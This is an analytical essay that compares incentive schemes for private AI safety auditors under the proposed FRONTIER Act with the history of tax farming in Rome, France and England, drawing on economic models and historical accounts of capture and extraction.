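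The model has 50 auditors and 50 companies. Each auditor first chooses whether to become high-quality by investing in good tools and staff, which costs it 1 unit of profit. A high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time in the main example, and a low-quality auditor never does. The companies see what the auditor has chosen and then follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when they face a high-quality auditor.

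Pairs of companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping precautions makes a company faster but may cause a disaster that destroys its prize. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

The paper focuses mainly on the "dilemma zone", where companies choose to be unsafe although they would do better as a group if all were safe. If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the group does better with safety once the chance of disaster passes about 33 percent. Without good auditors, competition keeps companies unsafe until the chance reaches about 78 percent.

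At a disaster risk of 60 percent, a high-quality auditor can change the companies' behavior. If a company's rival is always unsafe, the company does better by being safe only when the auditor is high-quality. With a low-quality auditor, it can expect about 30 percent of the prize (averaged over time) if it is unsafe too, and nothing if it is safe. With a high-quality auditor, it can expect about 25 percent if it is unsafe and 40 percent if it is safe, before the small cost of precautions.

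The government has two ways to spend 1.2 units per company on encouraging high quality. It can pay a bounty for each unsafe company that an auditor catches, or it can use a scheme called "vigilant incentives", in which it always pays the auditor but takes the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe company. The table shows an auditor's profit under each scheme.

| Companies' behavior | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
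|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a high-quality auditor | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Under the bounty, an auditor never profits from high quality. A larger bounty would not solve this for long. With a bounty of 2, a high-quality auditor would make a profit of 0.20 if companies were always unsafe, but companies would start to behave well whenever they faced a good auditor. The auditor would then catch nobody, lose 1 unit and stop investing in quality, and the companies would become unsafe again. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* describes a related problem in law enforcement, where enforcers who earn money from detections foresee that strong deterrence will reduce their income.

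Vigilant pay works better because the auditor also earns money when nothing goes wrong. An auditor facing companies of the conditional type knows that if it invests in high quality, they will be safe and it will keep 0.20. If it doesn't, they will be unsafe and the government will take back the payment, leaving the auditor with nothing. The payment therefore only has to be a little larger than the extra cost of high quality.

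Bova and colleagues model the long run by letting auditors and companies gradually copy peers who earn more. With bounties, auditors in the dilemma zone end up low-quality and companies unsafe. With vigilant pay, many auditors invest and much of the unsafe behavior disappears. Some remains because, when companies are safe regardless of the auditor, a low-quality auditor earns 1.20 and a high-quality one only 0.20 (top row of the table). Auditors therefore become complacent, and companies eventually take advantage.

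Combining the two schemes doesn't help. In the journal version, vigilant pay still worked when bounties made up 10 percent of the incentives, but 20 percent destabilized the system. The journal version also warns that reputations can act as hidden bounties. If auditors win future work mainly by catching companies, auditors with safe clients may be tempted to exaggerate.

### What the model assumes

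Vigilant pay depends on the government finding out what the auditor missed. In the model, the government takes back the payment every time the auditor fails to detect an unsafe company. If it discovered only a quarter of these failures, a low-quality auditor would keep three-quarters of its pay on average, and the payment would have to exceed 4 units, instead of 1, to make high quality worthwhile. At a discovery rate of one in ten, it would have to exceed 10. Failures involving catastrophic risks are particularly hard to discover because an unsafe AI model can go for years without causing a disaster.

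The paper doesn't model capture or collusion either, though it discusses both. A high-quality auditor facing companies of the conditional type earns only 0.20 more than a low-quality one, so a company could make low-quality auditing pay better with a side payment slightly larger than that. The paper acknowledges that the rewards of being first to market could outweigh any incentive the government offers. It also predicts that companies will pay more to auditors likely to judge them favorably, unless a prestigious auditor's approval is worth more.

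Vigilant pay also had weaker effects with about 10 AI companies than with 50, because the companies' behavior became more erratic. Frontier AI development looks much more like the smaller market. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, but the model leaves out competition between auditors, and including it might change this result, according to the paper.

They also compare private auditors with a government that inspects companies itself and catches just as many unsafe ones. The government eliminates unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone, and the auditors nearly do. But the government also slows companies down where the risks are low enough that speed would be better, while private auditors stop investing there because it isn't profitable. The authors prefer private auditors on balance, given how little anyone knows about the risks.

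That preference depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the basic model, the harm falls only on the company that caused it. If the model also includes large harms to the public, such as harms equal to 20 percent of the benefit of getting the technology early, excessive regulation is no longer an important concern. The advantage of private auditors over government inspectors would probably shrink, because it came from avoiding excessive regulation.

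### The license as a form of vigilant pay

The license rule in the FRONTIER Act resembles vigilant pay because an independent verification organization (IVO) could earn a living from safe companies but would lose its license for a failure it hadn't flagged.

Under vigilant pay, however, the government pays the auditor and takes the money back, while the bill leaves open who pays an IVO. If the developer does, the IVO has to weigh the risk of losing its license against the risk that the developer will dismiss it. An IVO with three clients worth $5 million each would lose $15 million if it lost its license, which is the amount at stake in the last row of the table on softened findings. With a 5 percent chance of exposure, that's too little to keep the IVO honest.

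The license rule is also much harsher on honest mistakes than a lost payment would be. A high-quality auditor in the main example misses an unsafe company 40 percent of the time, and the bill has no general exception for an IVO that did careful work and missed a danger nobody could reasonably have found. The journal version of the model includes a penalty for negligent auditors, and a large penalty removes low-quality auditing at all but the lowest risks. But the journal version also warns that if good auditors face large fines too, nobody may want to do the job. The bill's protection from lawsuits makes the work less risky, but it also weakens the incentive to be careful.

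A more optimistic commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, argues that IVOs will fear losing their licenses and will also compete on reputation and price, because no developer wants to hire one that is "slow or incompetent". Developers would probably avoid IVOs whose incompetence causes them trouble, but they might also avoid thorough ones, since a careful assessment may well be slower and more expensive.

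### Where extraction could return

Extraction becomes possible again when companies must buy an assessment and have few sellers to choose from. The largest existing developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the government licensing the first one with capacity to take on a client. If no others had qualified by then, several developers might have to hire the same firm. The bill doesn't cap fees, and it lets the IVO decide how often to report, as long as it reports at least every six months. An IVO that charged per report could double its income from a client by reporting quarterly instead of every six months. It would have to justify the extra reports by the level of risk, but a developer might be reluctant to argue with the firm that judges its safeguards.

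Even without a bounty, the license rule could encourage needless findings. An IVO is safer if it has already reported whatever later goes wrong, so it might list 60 minor weaknesses. To keep its license, it would also need to have recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored, so a vague list would protect it less. Still, developers could spend heavily on unimportant repairs, and officials could overlook the three findings that mattered. An IVO that also sold repair advice would have even more reason to find problems.

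Large developers might even welcome some of these costs. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that the state's power to compel and prohibit can help an industry as well as hurt it, so industries try to obtain regulation that suits them. An audit that costs $4 million a year would take 0.01 percent of the revenue of a company with $40 billion in annual sales, but 8 percent of the revenue of a company with $50 million.

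The bill's thresholds protect most small companies from this. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". Legally voluntary certificates seem more likely to exclude small companies. If hospitals, insurers and government agencies bought only from certified developers, a small company would have to pay for a certificate or lose those customers, even if its model posed little risk.

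## How did tax farming go wrong?

The tax farmers of the late Roman Republic probably have the worst reputation of any tax farmers. *The Perils of Privatization* finds that tax farming became more exploitative in this period and puts most of the blame on the senate, which was supposed to control the farmers. The senators had to act jointly as the farmers' principal, they had a "revolving-door" relationship with the farmers, and some of them had invested in tax farms.

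### Five-year leases in Asia

The province of Asia, in what is now western Turkey, was one of Rome's richest. Under a law of 123 BC, officials in Rome auctioned the right to collect its main tax, a tenth of the harvest, for five years at a time. A tax farmer with a lease that short has little reason to care what happens to the province afterwards. Suppose a district lawfully owes 100 a year, and in the last year of his lease the tax farmer takes another 50 by seizing the peasants' oxen. If the district then yields 20 less in each of the next five years, he has gained 50 and his successor loses 100. A company sure of winning the next auction would not seize the oxen, because it would bear the later loss itself.

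Auctions could make this worse, because the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the tax. If three bidders expect a tax worth 100 to yield 90, 110 and 120, the price will rise to about 110. The winner can then avoid a loss only by overcharging taxpayers or getting the price reduced. In 61 BC the company that held the Asian lease told the senate that it had bid too high and asked to be released. Cicero supported the request in public but called it disgraceful in a letter to his friend Atticus. Julius Caesar cut the price by a third two years later.

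Few figures exist for what the companies took, and their own accounts have not survived. Plutarch, writing well over a century later, reports that the Roman general Sulla fined the province 20,000 talents after a war. By about 70 BC its cities had paid twice that sum but still owed 120,000 talents because of interest. Plutarch blames both tax farmers and moneylenders. But the debt began as Sulla's fine, and much of the harm came from the interest.

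A governor who wanted to protect taxpayers took a political risk. Cicero warned his brother Quintus, who governed Asia, that opposing the tax farmers would alienate an important group in Rome, while giving in to them on everything would ruin the province. He also pointed out that the Greeks had tax farmers too, but he needed the companies' support and so had some reason to excuse them.

Restraining the tax companies was risky for Roman officials. In the 90s BC, Publius Rutilius Rufus served in the province of Asia under the governor Quintus Mucius Scaevola, and the two men restrained the companies there. In 92 BC a prosecutor in Rome charged Rutilius with extorting money from the province. The jurors came from the equestrian order, a class of wealthy men outside the senate that included the leading tax farmers, and they convicted him. Rutilius went into exile in the same province, where the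 city of Smyrna made him a citizen. Most of what is known about the trial comes from his admirers, and he wrote memoirs himself, but Smyrna is unlikely to have welcomed a man who had plundered it.

Rutilius's conviction benefited the tax companies even if nobody bribed his jurors, because any later official in Asia could see what had happened to a man who enforced the rules.

### From many bidders to one company

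Adam Smith expected bidders to band together and offer too little for the right to collect a tax. The number of bidders did fall in England and France, but largely because their kings wanted it to.

A letter of 1576 describes Elizabeth I waiting for several offers for her customs so she could choose the highest. In 1604 her successor, James I, merged the main customs duties into a single lease called the Great Farm, at a rent of £112,400 a year, which had risen to £172,500 by 1638. According to Johnson and Koyama, the lease went to syndicates of businessmen who could lend to the crown, which did not press them for the highest possible rent because it wanted the loans. These loans also helped Charles I rule without calling Parliament.

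In France, kings leased taxes parish by parish until the early sixteenth century and then gradually merged the leases. By the first half of the seventeenth century the largest farm supplied a third of all revenue from tax farming, and the two largest supplied half. In 1681 the main farms came under one company, the General Farm.

The French auctions had stopped working well before then, because the king also borrowed from the winners. In *The Cost of Credibility*, Johnson describes how Antoine Feydeau acquired two tax farms between 1619 and 1623 and lent money to the crown. In 1623 the crown threatened not to repay him unless he accepted a worse lease. Three years later he fled the country and the king confiscated his assets. Johnson writes that the crown ended more than a third of leases early between 1598 and 1655. Johnson and Koyama cite the same historian as Johnson does, but say that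 only a third ran their full term, so about two thirds would have ended early. Either rate would have led a sensible bidder to offer less than the tax was worth.

Revenue from the French tax farms went up when competition disappeared. Johnson reports that the farms' real value rose fourfold between 1661 and 1675, although neither trade nor tax rates increased much. This may be because the financiers, as a group, could hold the king to his leases, which made the leases worth more. Smith's reasoning about bidders doesn't account for this collective power.

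The kings knew that the bidders had combined, and had often arranged it, so "collusion" is only partly the right word. The public knew much less. Ministers did not always want a better offer. Cardinal Fleury, who effectively ruled France from 1726 until the early 1740s, once refused a higher competing bid for the tobacco farm. The General Farm paid him 300,000 livres for every lease signed while he was in office.

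### What the General Farm earned

The best figures on the company's profits come from a manuscript summary of its accounts for 1726 to 1756. *Why did Chambres de Justice disappear in 18th-century France?* (Félix, 2018) uses it to estimate that the king received about 75 of every 100 livres that taxpayers paid to the farm. Collection cost about 15 and the farmers kept 8 (the averages leave about 2 unexplained). Each of the 40 farmers in this period made about 250,000 livres a year, roughly 500 times the income of an ordinary peasant family.

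| Lease | Total profit (million livres) | Profit per farmer per year (livres) | Return on working capital | Return after counting loans to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1726–32 | 43 | 178,422 | 45% | 35% |
| 1732–38 | 56 | 235,377 | 44% | 34% |
| 1738–44 | 61 | 253,651 | 33% | 29% |
| 1744–50 | 78 | 324,979 | 44% | 38% |
| 1750–56 | 65 | 271,197 | 42% | 35% |

Profit here includes the farmers' salaries and the interest on the money they put in. Félix considers the higher set of returns implausible and prefers the lower one, though its last two figures depend on his own corrections to the recorded loans. Johnson gives an average of 19 percent and a maximum of 37 percent, based on earlier work by the historian Eugene White. Part of the disagreement is about whether an 8 million livre deposit with the treasury counts as the farmers' own capital. Félix thinks it doesn't, because their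 subcontractors put up a similar sum.

White (2004) points out in *From privatized to government‐administered tax collection* that the farmers bore the risk of fluctuating tax receipts, so some of these high returns were presumably a reward for that risk. But the company made money on all five leases in the table, and made the most on one that began in the middle of a war. Leases also normally set separate prices for war and peace.

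The king was a greater risk. During the Nine Years' War, the finance minister told the farmers that the crown would bear all the losses and that he would reward them for their work. Taxes then fell far short of the supposed lease price, and losses from 1692 to 1697 totaled nearly 52 million livres before reductions. The next lease earned a profit of 11.6 million, but a new minister let the farmers keep only 2 million and took the rest. A financier who remembered this might well have wanted a high return in 1726. But Fleury mostly honored the contracts, so the farmers earned a return suited to lending to a dangerous borrower even though the crown had become fairly reliable.

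These figures measure what the farmers earned under their contracts, not extraction in the strict sense. Money that a guard extorted at a customs post would not appear in the company's accounts.

### A lender the king could not dismiss

The General Farm supplied about 40 percent of French tax revenue in the mid-eighteenth century and was one of the crown's largest creditors. Johnson calculates that it lent the king 244 million livres between 1750 and 1768, more than a quarter of his long-term borrowing. The company also sold its own short-term notes to the public, and about 60 million livres' worth were in circulation in 1762.

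The farmers routinely paid finance ministers. The 300,000 livres for a new lease came in six installments, and if a minister left office before the last one, his successor received the rest. The successor then had an income from a lease he might have wanted to cancel. In 1774 the farmers added 22,000 livres in pensions for the minister's family.

Courtiers also held secret shares, known as *croupes*, in the farmers' seats. In 1776, 38 of the 60 seats were divided this way. The reforming minister Turgot allowed the list of shareholders to be published that year, and it caused a scandal. The list included the king himself, the late king's mistress Madame du Barry, and relatives of the previous finance minister, Terray. Johnson suggests that the crown may have left the company alone partly because the crown owned some of it.

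The shares also had an ordinary business purpose. The company needed 92 million livres of working capital in 1768, too much for 60 people to provide easily. The shares were not always the farmers' idea. Legay writes in *Bénéfices (de la Ferme générale)* that Terray burdened many of the farmers with shares and pensions for other people. The farmers probably saw this as more like extortion than bribery, but it had much the same effect on reform, since people close to the king lost money if the company did.

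Turgot refused the customary payment and tried to audit the company. By mid-1776 his enemies, including many of the farmers, had forced him from office, although bread riots had also weakened him. His successor, Necker, was more careful. In 1780 he cut the number of farmers from 60 to 40, but he paid 1.56 million livres to each farmer who left and agreed to a law reserving future places for the sons of current farmers.

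In October 1783 another finance minister, d'Ormesson, canceled the lease before it expired. Holders of the company's notes demanded 30 million livres back at once, and the company refused to pay. Thirty of the farmers then explained to Louis XVI what a default would do to his finances. Johnson says the king dismissed d'Ormesson and restored the lease within a week. Félix dates the cancellation to October 24 and the restoration to November 9, just over two weeks later.

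It isn't obvious that this was capture. The king had broken a contract, investors had panicked, and he gave in by promising to respect his commitments. Many people would have wanted him to make that promise whoever held the lease. The company could evidently protect its position better than its profits, since the farmers could not stop the crown from taking their money in other ways. The crown suspended payment on their notes in 1759 and again in 1770, and in 1774 Terray raised the lease price by 20 million livres a year, to 152 million.

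Johnson argues that the General Farm's influence did serious damage, because ministers who could not reform the tax farms had to invent temporary taxes instead. The farms' share of revenue fell from 40 percent in 1753 to 30 percent in the 1780s. Britain, which had replaced its tax farmers with officials, raised its taxes from 17 to 22 percent of national income over the century, while the French share declined. But Britain also had a parliament that guaranteed the state's debts, and France exempted many of its richest people from taxes. Comparing the two countries therefore cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the General Farm's influence.

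AI auditors do not lend money to governments, so they lack the company's main source of power. They could still become difficult to dismiss. If the United States licensed only two IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, revoking one license would leave the other firm to assess every large developer. An official might hesitate to revoke a license even with good evidence of negligence.

### Only the farmers held the books

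The king could at least learn from an auction what several bidders thought a tax was worth. Once there was only one company, ministers had to negotiate with the people who kept the accounts.

In May 1794, Dupin de Beaumont explained to the revolutionary Convention how the farmers had used this advantage (*Rapport, présenté par Dupin au nom des comités de sûreté générale*). Before each new lease, they gave the minister a table of average receipts and expenses over nine years, and he based the price on the difference. According to Dupin, the farmers had listed 8.0 million livres of interest on their own money as a collection cost. As a pretext, they had also added 2.9 million in interest from the state to the receipts. Together, these entries lowered the lease price by 5.1 million livres a year, or about 3 percent of the price agreed in 1774.

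The farmers replied that ministers had known about the interest all along, and produced official tax rolls showing that the government had taxed exactly this 8.0 million. That seems a strong defense against the charge of deception. Dupin de Beaumont answered that taxing a payment did not authorize it, and that no lease or registered decree allowed it. He was making a case against the farmers, 28 of whom went to the guillotine that year. His account is still useful because the farmers themselves admitted that they had counted the interest as a cost.

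The two sides also disagreed about a bargain made in 1774. Terray had been taking 30 percent of the farm's profits in tax. The crown gave this up for a share of whatever the company collected above the lease price: 50 percent of the first 4 million livres, 40 percent of the next 4 million, 30 percent of the next 4 million and 20 percent of the rest. The king would get more than from a 30 percent tax on the same surplus if the surplus was below 24 million livres, and less if it was above. Dupin de Beaumont claimed that the farmers proposed the exchange because they knew they would easily beat the lease price, while the farmers said that the minister had forced it on them. The farmers were in a much better position than the crown to estimate the surplus.

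Estimates of the profit on this lease still vary. Legay reports Necker's figure of 55.5 million livres, and Félix gives 97 million. Félix includes salaries and interest, which account for 29 million of the difference.

Secrecy also hurt the farmers. When Fleury restored the General Farm in 1726, rival financiers claimed that it would make about 100 million livres in six years, but it made 43 million. A 1763 pamphlet put the cost of tax farming at four times what the treasury received, and in 1768 a reformer calculated that financiers kept 47 percent of all taxes. But Félix's accounts suggest that costs and profits together took less than a quarter of what the farm collected.

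Even the price in a lease could be misleading. Félix cites Malezieu, an eighteenth-century historian of the farms, who believed that France had inflated its lease prices in 1687 to impress its enemies. War broke out the next year, and by the end of 1691 one of the companies had lost 12.6 million livres.

An AI regulator would be in a similar position if it had to negotiate safety standards using figures from the firms that had to meet those standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would receive reports from IVOs, which would help, but it would still be seeing someone else's summary of the evidence.

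### Heavier taxes and more riots

One explanation for the General Farm's deep unpopularity is that its taxes were heavy. *Extractive Taxation and the French Revolution* (Giommoni, Loumeau and Tabellini, 2026) tests this with records of riots between 1750 and 1789. It first compares local court districts with different tax burdens around 1780. Moving from a district at the 25th percentile (16 livres a head) to one at the 75th (25 livres) more than doubles the number of riots, after accounting for wheat prices, sales of Enlightenment books, and the numbers of nobles and tax police brigades. Indirect taxes, most of which the General Farm collected, account for the relationship, while direct taxes show no clear effect.

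Districts with heavy taxes may have been unusual in other ways, so the paper also looks at borders within France where the salt tax and customs duties changed abruptly. These borders were often centuries old, and one partly followed the front lines of the Hundred Years' War. At the salt tax border, an average household on the high-tax side paid about 13 percent of its income in salt tax, compared with 2.5 percent on the low-tax side. Households could not avoid the tax by using less salt, because the law required a minimum purchase.

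Giommoni and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, which compares towns and villages within about 25 kilometers of a border and looks for a sudden change at the line. Soil, literacy, roads and wheat prices are similar on both sides, but indirect taxes jump by about 60 percent. The number of riots jumps by 91 percent of the average, and in the 1780s alone it roughly doubles at the border. The whole increase comes from riots about taxes, with no change in food or labor riots. The difference disappears after 1790, when France abolished both levies. The researchers also find no jump when they repeat the test with the borders shifted a few kilometers, or at administrative borders where taxes stayed much the same.

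The effect appeared only in places where the difference in taxes was large, and in those with more exposure to Enlightenment ideas. Bad harvests widened the gap. A summer 10 percent hotter than usual raised the number of riots by about 10 percent more on the high-tax side. The Great Fear, the wave of rural panic and attacks on manor houses in July and August 1789, was also more likely to start in high-tax districts. That result is less secure because it comes from comparing whole districts across France.

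This is good evidence that heavy indirect taxes caused unrest. It is weak evidence about tax farming itself, because the General Farm ran both taxes and the study compares higher rates with lower ones. Salaried officials collecting the same salt tax might have faced the same riots. The lists of grievances that communities drew up in 1789 are consistent with this. Commoners in heavily taxed districts complained more about the cost of taxes, about unequal treatment, and about the crown and its tax farmers taking money without giving anything in return. But they complained no more about intrusive enforcement, the grievance most directly about how collectors behaved.

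Enforcement did cause trouble elsewhere. Davoine and others, cited by Giommoni and colleagues, found that the special courts France created in the 1730s to try salt smugglers led to a surge of violent conflicts. But smuggling was profitable only because the king's tax made salt so much more expensive on one side of a border than on the other.

People could be similarly confused about AI audits. Replacing a private auditor with a government inspector wouldn't make the public safer if both had to apply the same weak safety framework.

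### Were Smith and Montesquieu right?

Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), compared a ruler who collects taxes through his own officials to a careful father who collects his own rents. Such a ruler can ease off when his people are short of money, and he keeps the profits that would otherwise go to tax farmers. Montesquieu's more original argument was that tax farmers become rich enough to obtain bad laws from the ruler in return for immediate cash, and so gain power over legislation without holding office.

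Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that in an emergency, tax farmers tell the king they cannot pay their rent without harsher laws, and he cannot refuse. Smith thought this was why the cruelest revenue laws were found in countries that farmed most of their taxes. He added that tax farmers would hardly care if every taxpayer went bankrupt the day after the lease expired.

That last argument fits the five-year leases in Asia better than the General Farm. Félix notes that the 40 farmers of 1726 were still broadly the same people in 1756, so they had good reason to protect the next lease's receipts. Their long tenure also gave them time to entrench themselves at court. Longer contracts thus weakened the incentive for extraction but encouraged capture. Choosing how long an AI auditor should serve involves a similar tradeoff, since an auditor who is about to leave has less to lose from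 poor work.

Smith was right that there were profits to save, though they were smaller than contemporaries believed. The General Farm's partners shared an average of about 38 million livres per lease, on top of their salaries and interest. A public service that paid the same salaries and interest, and collected equally well, would have saved about 5 livres in every 100 collected. Cheaper loans would have saved more. Smith also understood that the collector was only part of the problem. He wanted France to put its salt tax and customs under government management and also make them uniform across the country.

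The d'Ormesson affair, in which financiers got a minister's decision reversed within days, fits Montesquieu's political argument well. The argument explains less about why the salt tax was so unequal, because much of that inequality predated the General Farm. Montesquieu also made an exception for new taxes, which a ruler might farm out at first because the profit motive would lead farmers to find ways of preventing fraud that officials would never think of. Officials could take over once those methods were established.

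Both writers also need evidence that officials behaved better, and that evidence is mixed. Johnson and Koyama describe embezzlement and corruption among early modern officials as one reason states turned to tax farmers. The General Farm also managed some taxes directly for the king and was supposed to hand over everything it collected. Dupin de Beaumont accused the farmers of charging these accounts with bad debts from their own leases, and of keeping the king's money for two to four years after the accounts were settled. If he was right, they profited even from taxes on which they had no claim to the surplus.

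## Why did states take tax collection in-house?

England took over customs collection in 1671 with little planning, more than a century before revolutionaries abolished the French General Farm. The crown had agreed to lease the customs to a syndicate led by Sir William Bucknall, which had outbid a rival group under Sir Richard Ford. Bucknall then quarreled with Thomas Clifford, a Treasury minister, and lost the contract on September 24, according to a biography of Bucknall on the Pepys Diary website. AIM25, a catalog of London archives, records that the crown created a Board of Customs after negotiations for a new farm broke down.

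English rulers had tried direct collection before the board of 1671, which was unusual mainly because it lasted. *Standardizing the Fiscal State* (Johnson and Koyama 2012, an early draft) describes attempts in the early fourteenth century to control how local men collected the customs. By mid-century the crown had given up on finding trustworthy controllers and left the work to local officeholders, who had little reason to press their friends and relatives for money. In 1641 Parliament took away the farmers' leases and later fined them £150,000. But it leased out its own new excise in 1650, and Charles II leased the customs again in 1662.

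### What the crown took over

Eleven days before Bucknall lost his contract, the Treasury wrote to the outgoing customs farmers, whose four-year lease was ending. It invoked a clause in the lease requiring them to report their receipts and profits for the first three years, and any deductions from their rent (Calendar of Treasury Books, *Entry Book*, 1908). These were still the farmers' own figures, but the king also had his own officers in the ports. On September 25 the Treasury was waiting for those officers' certificate on wine before it settled the farmers' deductions (Calendar of Treasury Books, *Minute Book* for September, 1908).

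In October the new commissioners brought the Treasury a list of sixteen points. The list survives in the next month's *Minute Book* (1908). Several points show the board borrowing the farmers' methods. To settle accounts with the outgoing farmers, the Treasury told the commissioners to find out what had happened when those farmers took over from their predecessors. Henry Deane and Edward Lane had been active in seizing goods for the farmers, and the commissioners asked whether to give them the same powers, since the crown's list of posts included no such officer.

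The board had to supervise officers who no longer worked for someone who kept the surplus revenue. One method was to require security from them, a sum they could forfeit for misconduct. The commissioners proposed £1,200 for London's receiver of import duties, £1,000 for the warehouse keeper and £50 for a watchman. Outside London, a collector's security had to equal at least a quarter of his port's yearly receipts. Other officers there had to give three times their salary, or £50 if that was more. The security gave an official something to lose, much as a well-paid job does in Becker and Stigler's theory of honest enforcement.

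Another method was to separate inspecting from handling money. At Bristol, the Treasury appointed a surveyor who could inspect all the business the collector could but could not receive payments.

Favoritism continued after the change. The Treasury kept control of nearly all appointments in the port of London. It told the commissioners to replace a land waiter, an officer who checked goods as they came ashore, with the son of Baron Turner. It reserved the next such vacancy for a nominee of Edward Backwell, a banker who had been one of the customs farmers.

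The crown also lost a source of cash. Sir Stephen Fox, a royal paymaster, was supposed to receive £14,000 from the new customs farmers' advance. The day after the cancellation, the Treasury moved his claim to the excise, which was still under lease. Bucknall and his associates controlled about three quarters of the excise at the time, so the Treasury had partly moved the claim from one of Bucknall's farms to another. The Treasury also still had earlier debts to the customs farmers. In a minute of October 22, it ordered interest for them on a loan of £200,000.

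### The excise follows in 1683

The Treasury didn't regard the new arrangement as permanent. Thomas Osborne, better known as the Earl of Danby, was Lord Treasurer from 1673 to 1678 and strongly preferred farming because it provided a firmer basis for credit. Ministers tried to make a new deal for the customs throughout the 1670s, according to Johnson and Koyama, while the excise farmers kept lending, advancing £250,000 in 1677.

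By then the Treasury had to check accounts even when it leased out a tax. When excise farmers held back money because they expected a rent reduction, an order published by British History Online told officials to find out what the farmers had made, with expenses proved on oath, and to refuse the reduction if the farmers had not lost money. A state that investigates its contractors' profits this closely already has some of the skills it needs to collect the tax itself.

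Charles II ended excise farming in June 1683. In *A Proclamation For the putting in Execution of the several Laws*, he explained that the crown had tried leasing the excise county by county, leasing it as a whole, and mixing farming with management for an allowance. The farmers and managers had all complained that justices of the peace, the local magistrates, obstructed them. Some justices refused to hear excise cases, and others ruled against the plain evidence of the excise officers. They often said this was because the profits went to the farmers and managers instead of the king's Exchequer.

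The king therefore appointed seven commissioners to pay the whole revenue into the Exchequer, and ordered the justices to enforce the law. At least one of the seven, the economist Charles Davenant, had already been an excise commissioner for about five years. Direct collection did not guarantee that the board was separate from the trade it taxed, either. A critic later complained that one of the excise commissioners was a brewer.

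Over time the excise developed a hierarchy. A statute that put malt duties under the Commissioners of Excise lists subcommissioners, collectors, supervisors and gaugers (who measured the goods), and lets the commissioners dismiss them. The service also moved its officers often, which presumably made it harder for them to become too friendly with the brewers they inspected. But Thomas Paine, an exciseman before he became a revolutionary writer, complained in *Case of the Excise Officers* that few officers with families could afford to move so often. He had lent money to one man who said he would otherwise have had to cheat his creditors and desert his post.

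*Optimal Rent Extraction in Pre-Industrial England and France* (2005) reports that English finances improved dramatically after the change to direct collection, compared with both the old system and France. British History Online's *Excise Commissioners' Cash Account* records £614,919 from the excise on beer, ale and a few other goods in the year to June 1690. It also lists about £49,000 in unpaid excise from before 1663, but only £30 from a later period of farming, perhaps because tax farmers had to absorb unpaid taxes themselves.

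It is unclear how much of the improvement came from using officials. *Optimal Rent Extraction* treats the end of tax farming together with the end of royal monopolies, and English trade, tax rates and politics changed over the same decades. But a permanent service made it easier to introduce new taxes, because Parliament could assign them to an existing board instead of finding a contractor who could estimate their yield. One statute did this in a section headed *Duty to be levied by Commissioners of the Customs in England*. *Determinants of the Growth of the State* (2001) finds that war raised taxes in England and France by much more when the administration was centralized and bureaucratic.

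### Why a king who borrows wants one syndicate

Johnson and Koyama have the most complete theory of how tax farming could lead to its own replacement. In their model, a crown can auction a tax, lease it to a single syndicate of financiers or collect it directly. Potential collectors have different costs. The syndicate has average costs, while the crown's own officials cost as much as the least efficient tax farmer.

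Suppose the tax would be worth 120 to the cheapest collector, 100 to the syndicate and 80 to the crown if it did the work itself. An auction with many bidders brings in nearly 120. With a syndicate, the crown has to bargain. Both sides know the crown could get 80 by collecting the tax itself, so in the model they equally split the extra 20 that the syndicate would bring in, and the crown receives 90. A crown that doesn't need to borrow should therefore hold an auction.

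Suppose the king wants a loan of 20 from the tax farmer, who will deduct it from what he owes in the second half of the lease. Once the king has the money, he can cancel the lease and sell the second half to someone else. If the new farmer pays 3 less than the old one would have, the king still gains 17 by cheating. With more bidders, the new price gets closer to the original, so cheating costs the king even less. A farmer who understands this won't lend, even if he expects to deal with the king for many years, because he can't punish the king by himself.

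If the king cheats a syndicate, he has to collect the tax with his own officials from then on. Suppose he cheats halfway through a lease, after the syndicate has paid him 45 of the usual 90. He then collects 40 himself and keeps the loan of 20, for a total of 105, which is 15 more than if he had kept his word. But in every later lease he gets 80 instead of 90.

Whether the 15 is worth it depends on the king's patience, which economists write as δ. If δ is 0.6, the promise of 100 in the next lease is worth 60 to him now. Let x be the loan and ΔV a quarter of the gap between the tax's value under the syndicate and under direct collection. The king repays if

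δ ≥ (x − ΔV) / (x + ΔV).

It is a quarter because bargaining gives the king half the gap for a whole lease, and he has received half of that by the time he can cheat. In the example, ΔV is 5, so δ must be at least 15/25, or 0.6.

A war makes the king less patient and makes him want a bigger loan, and either change can break this arrangement. If x rises from 20 to 60 while everything else stays the same, the required δ rises to about 0.85.

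### Standard measures and the end of the syndicate

The crown could also spend money on standardization, such as uniform weights, measures and tax rules, but it has little reason to while auctions work well. A local nobleman who already knows his district's unusual measures can bid high without reform, and the crown captures most of the benefit of his knowledge through the price. Under a syndicate, no auction selects him, so the crown gains more from making tax collection easier for everybody.

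Standardization reduces the average cost of collection and the differences between good and bad collectors. Suppose it raises the value of the tax to 104 under the syndicate and 100 under direct collection. The table shows the result with the same loan of 20.

| | Before standardization | After standardization |
|---|---|---|
| Value under the syndicate | 100 | 104 |
| Value under direct collection | 80 | 100 |
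| King's income per lease if he repays | 90 | 102 |
| Income in the lease when he cheats, including the loan | 105 | 121 |
| Income per lease afterwards | 80 | 100 |
| Patience (δ) needed for him to repay | 0.6 | About 0.9 |

The reform earns the king another 12 per lease, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that gain over time. But it makes the syndicate almost dispensable, since he now loses only 2 per lease without it. A king with a δ of 0.8 could have borrowed up to 45 before the reform, but afterwards the syndicate can't safely lend him more than 9. If he needs more, he has to find another lender, and then has little reason to keep the syndicate at all.

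Johnson and Koyama think this is roughly what happened in England, which was more uniform than France to begin with. Evidence from other countries supports the part of their theory about borrowing. Spain could borrow from Genoese bankers, and the Dutch provinces borrowed cheaply from the public. Neither formed a national syndicate. Most leases in Holland lasted only six months or a year, and representatives of other cities supervised the auctions to prevent fraud.

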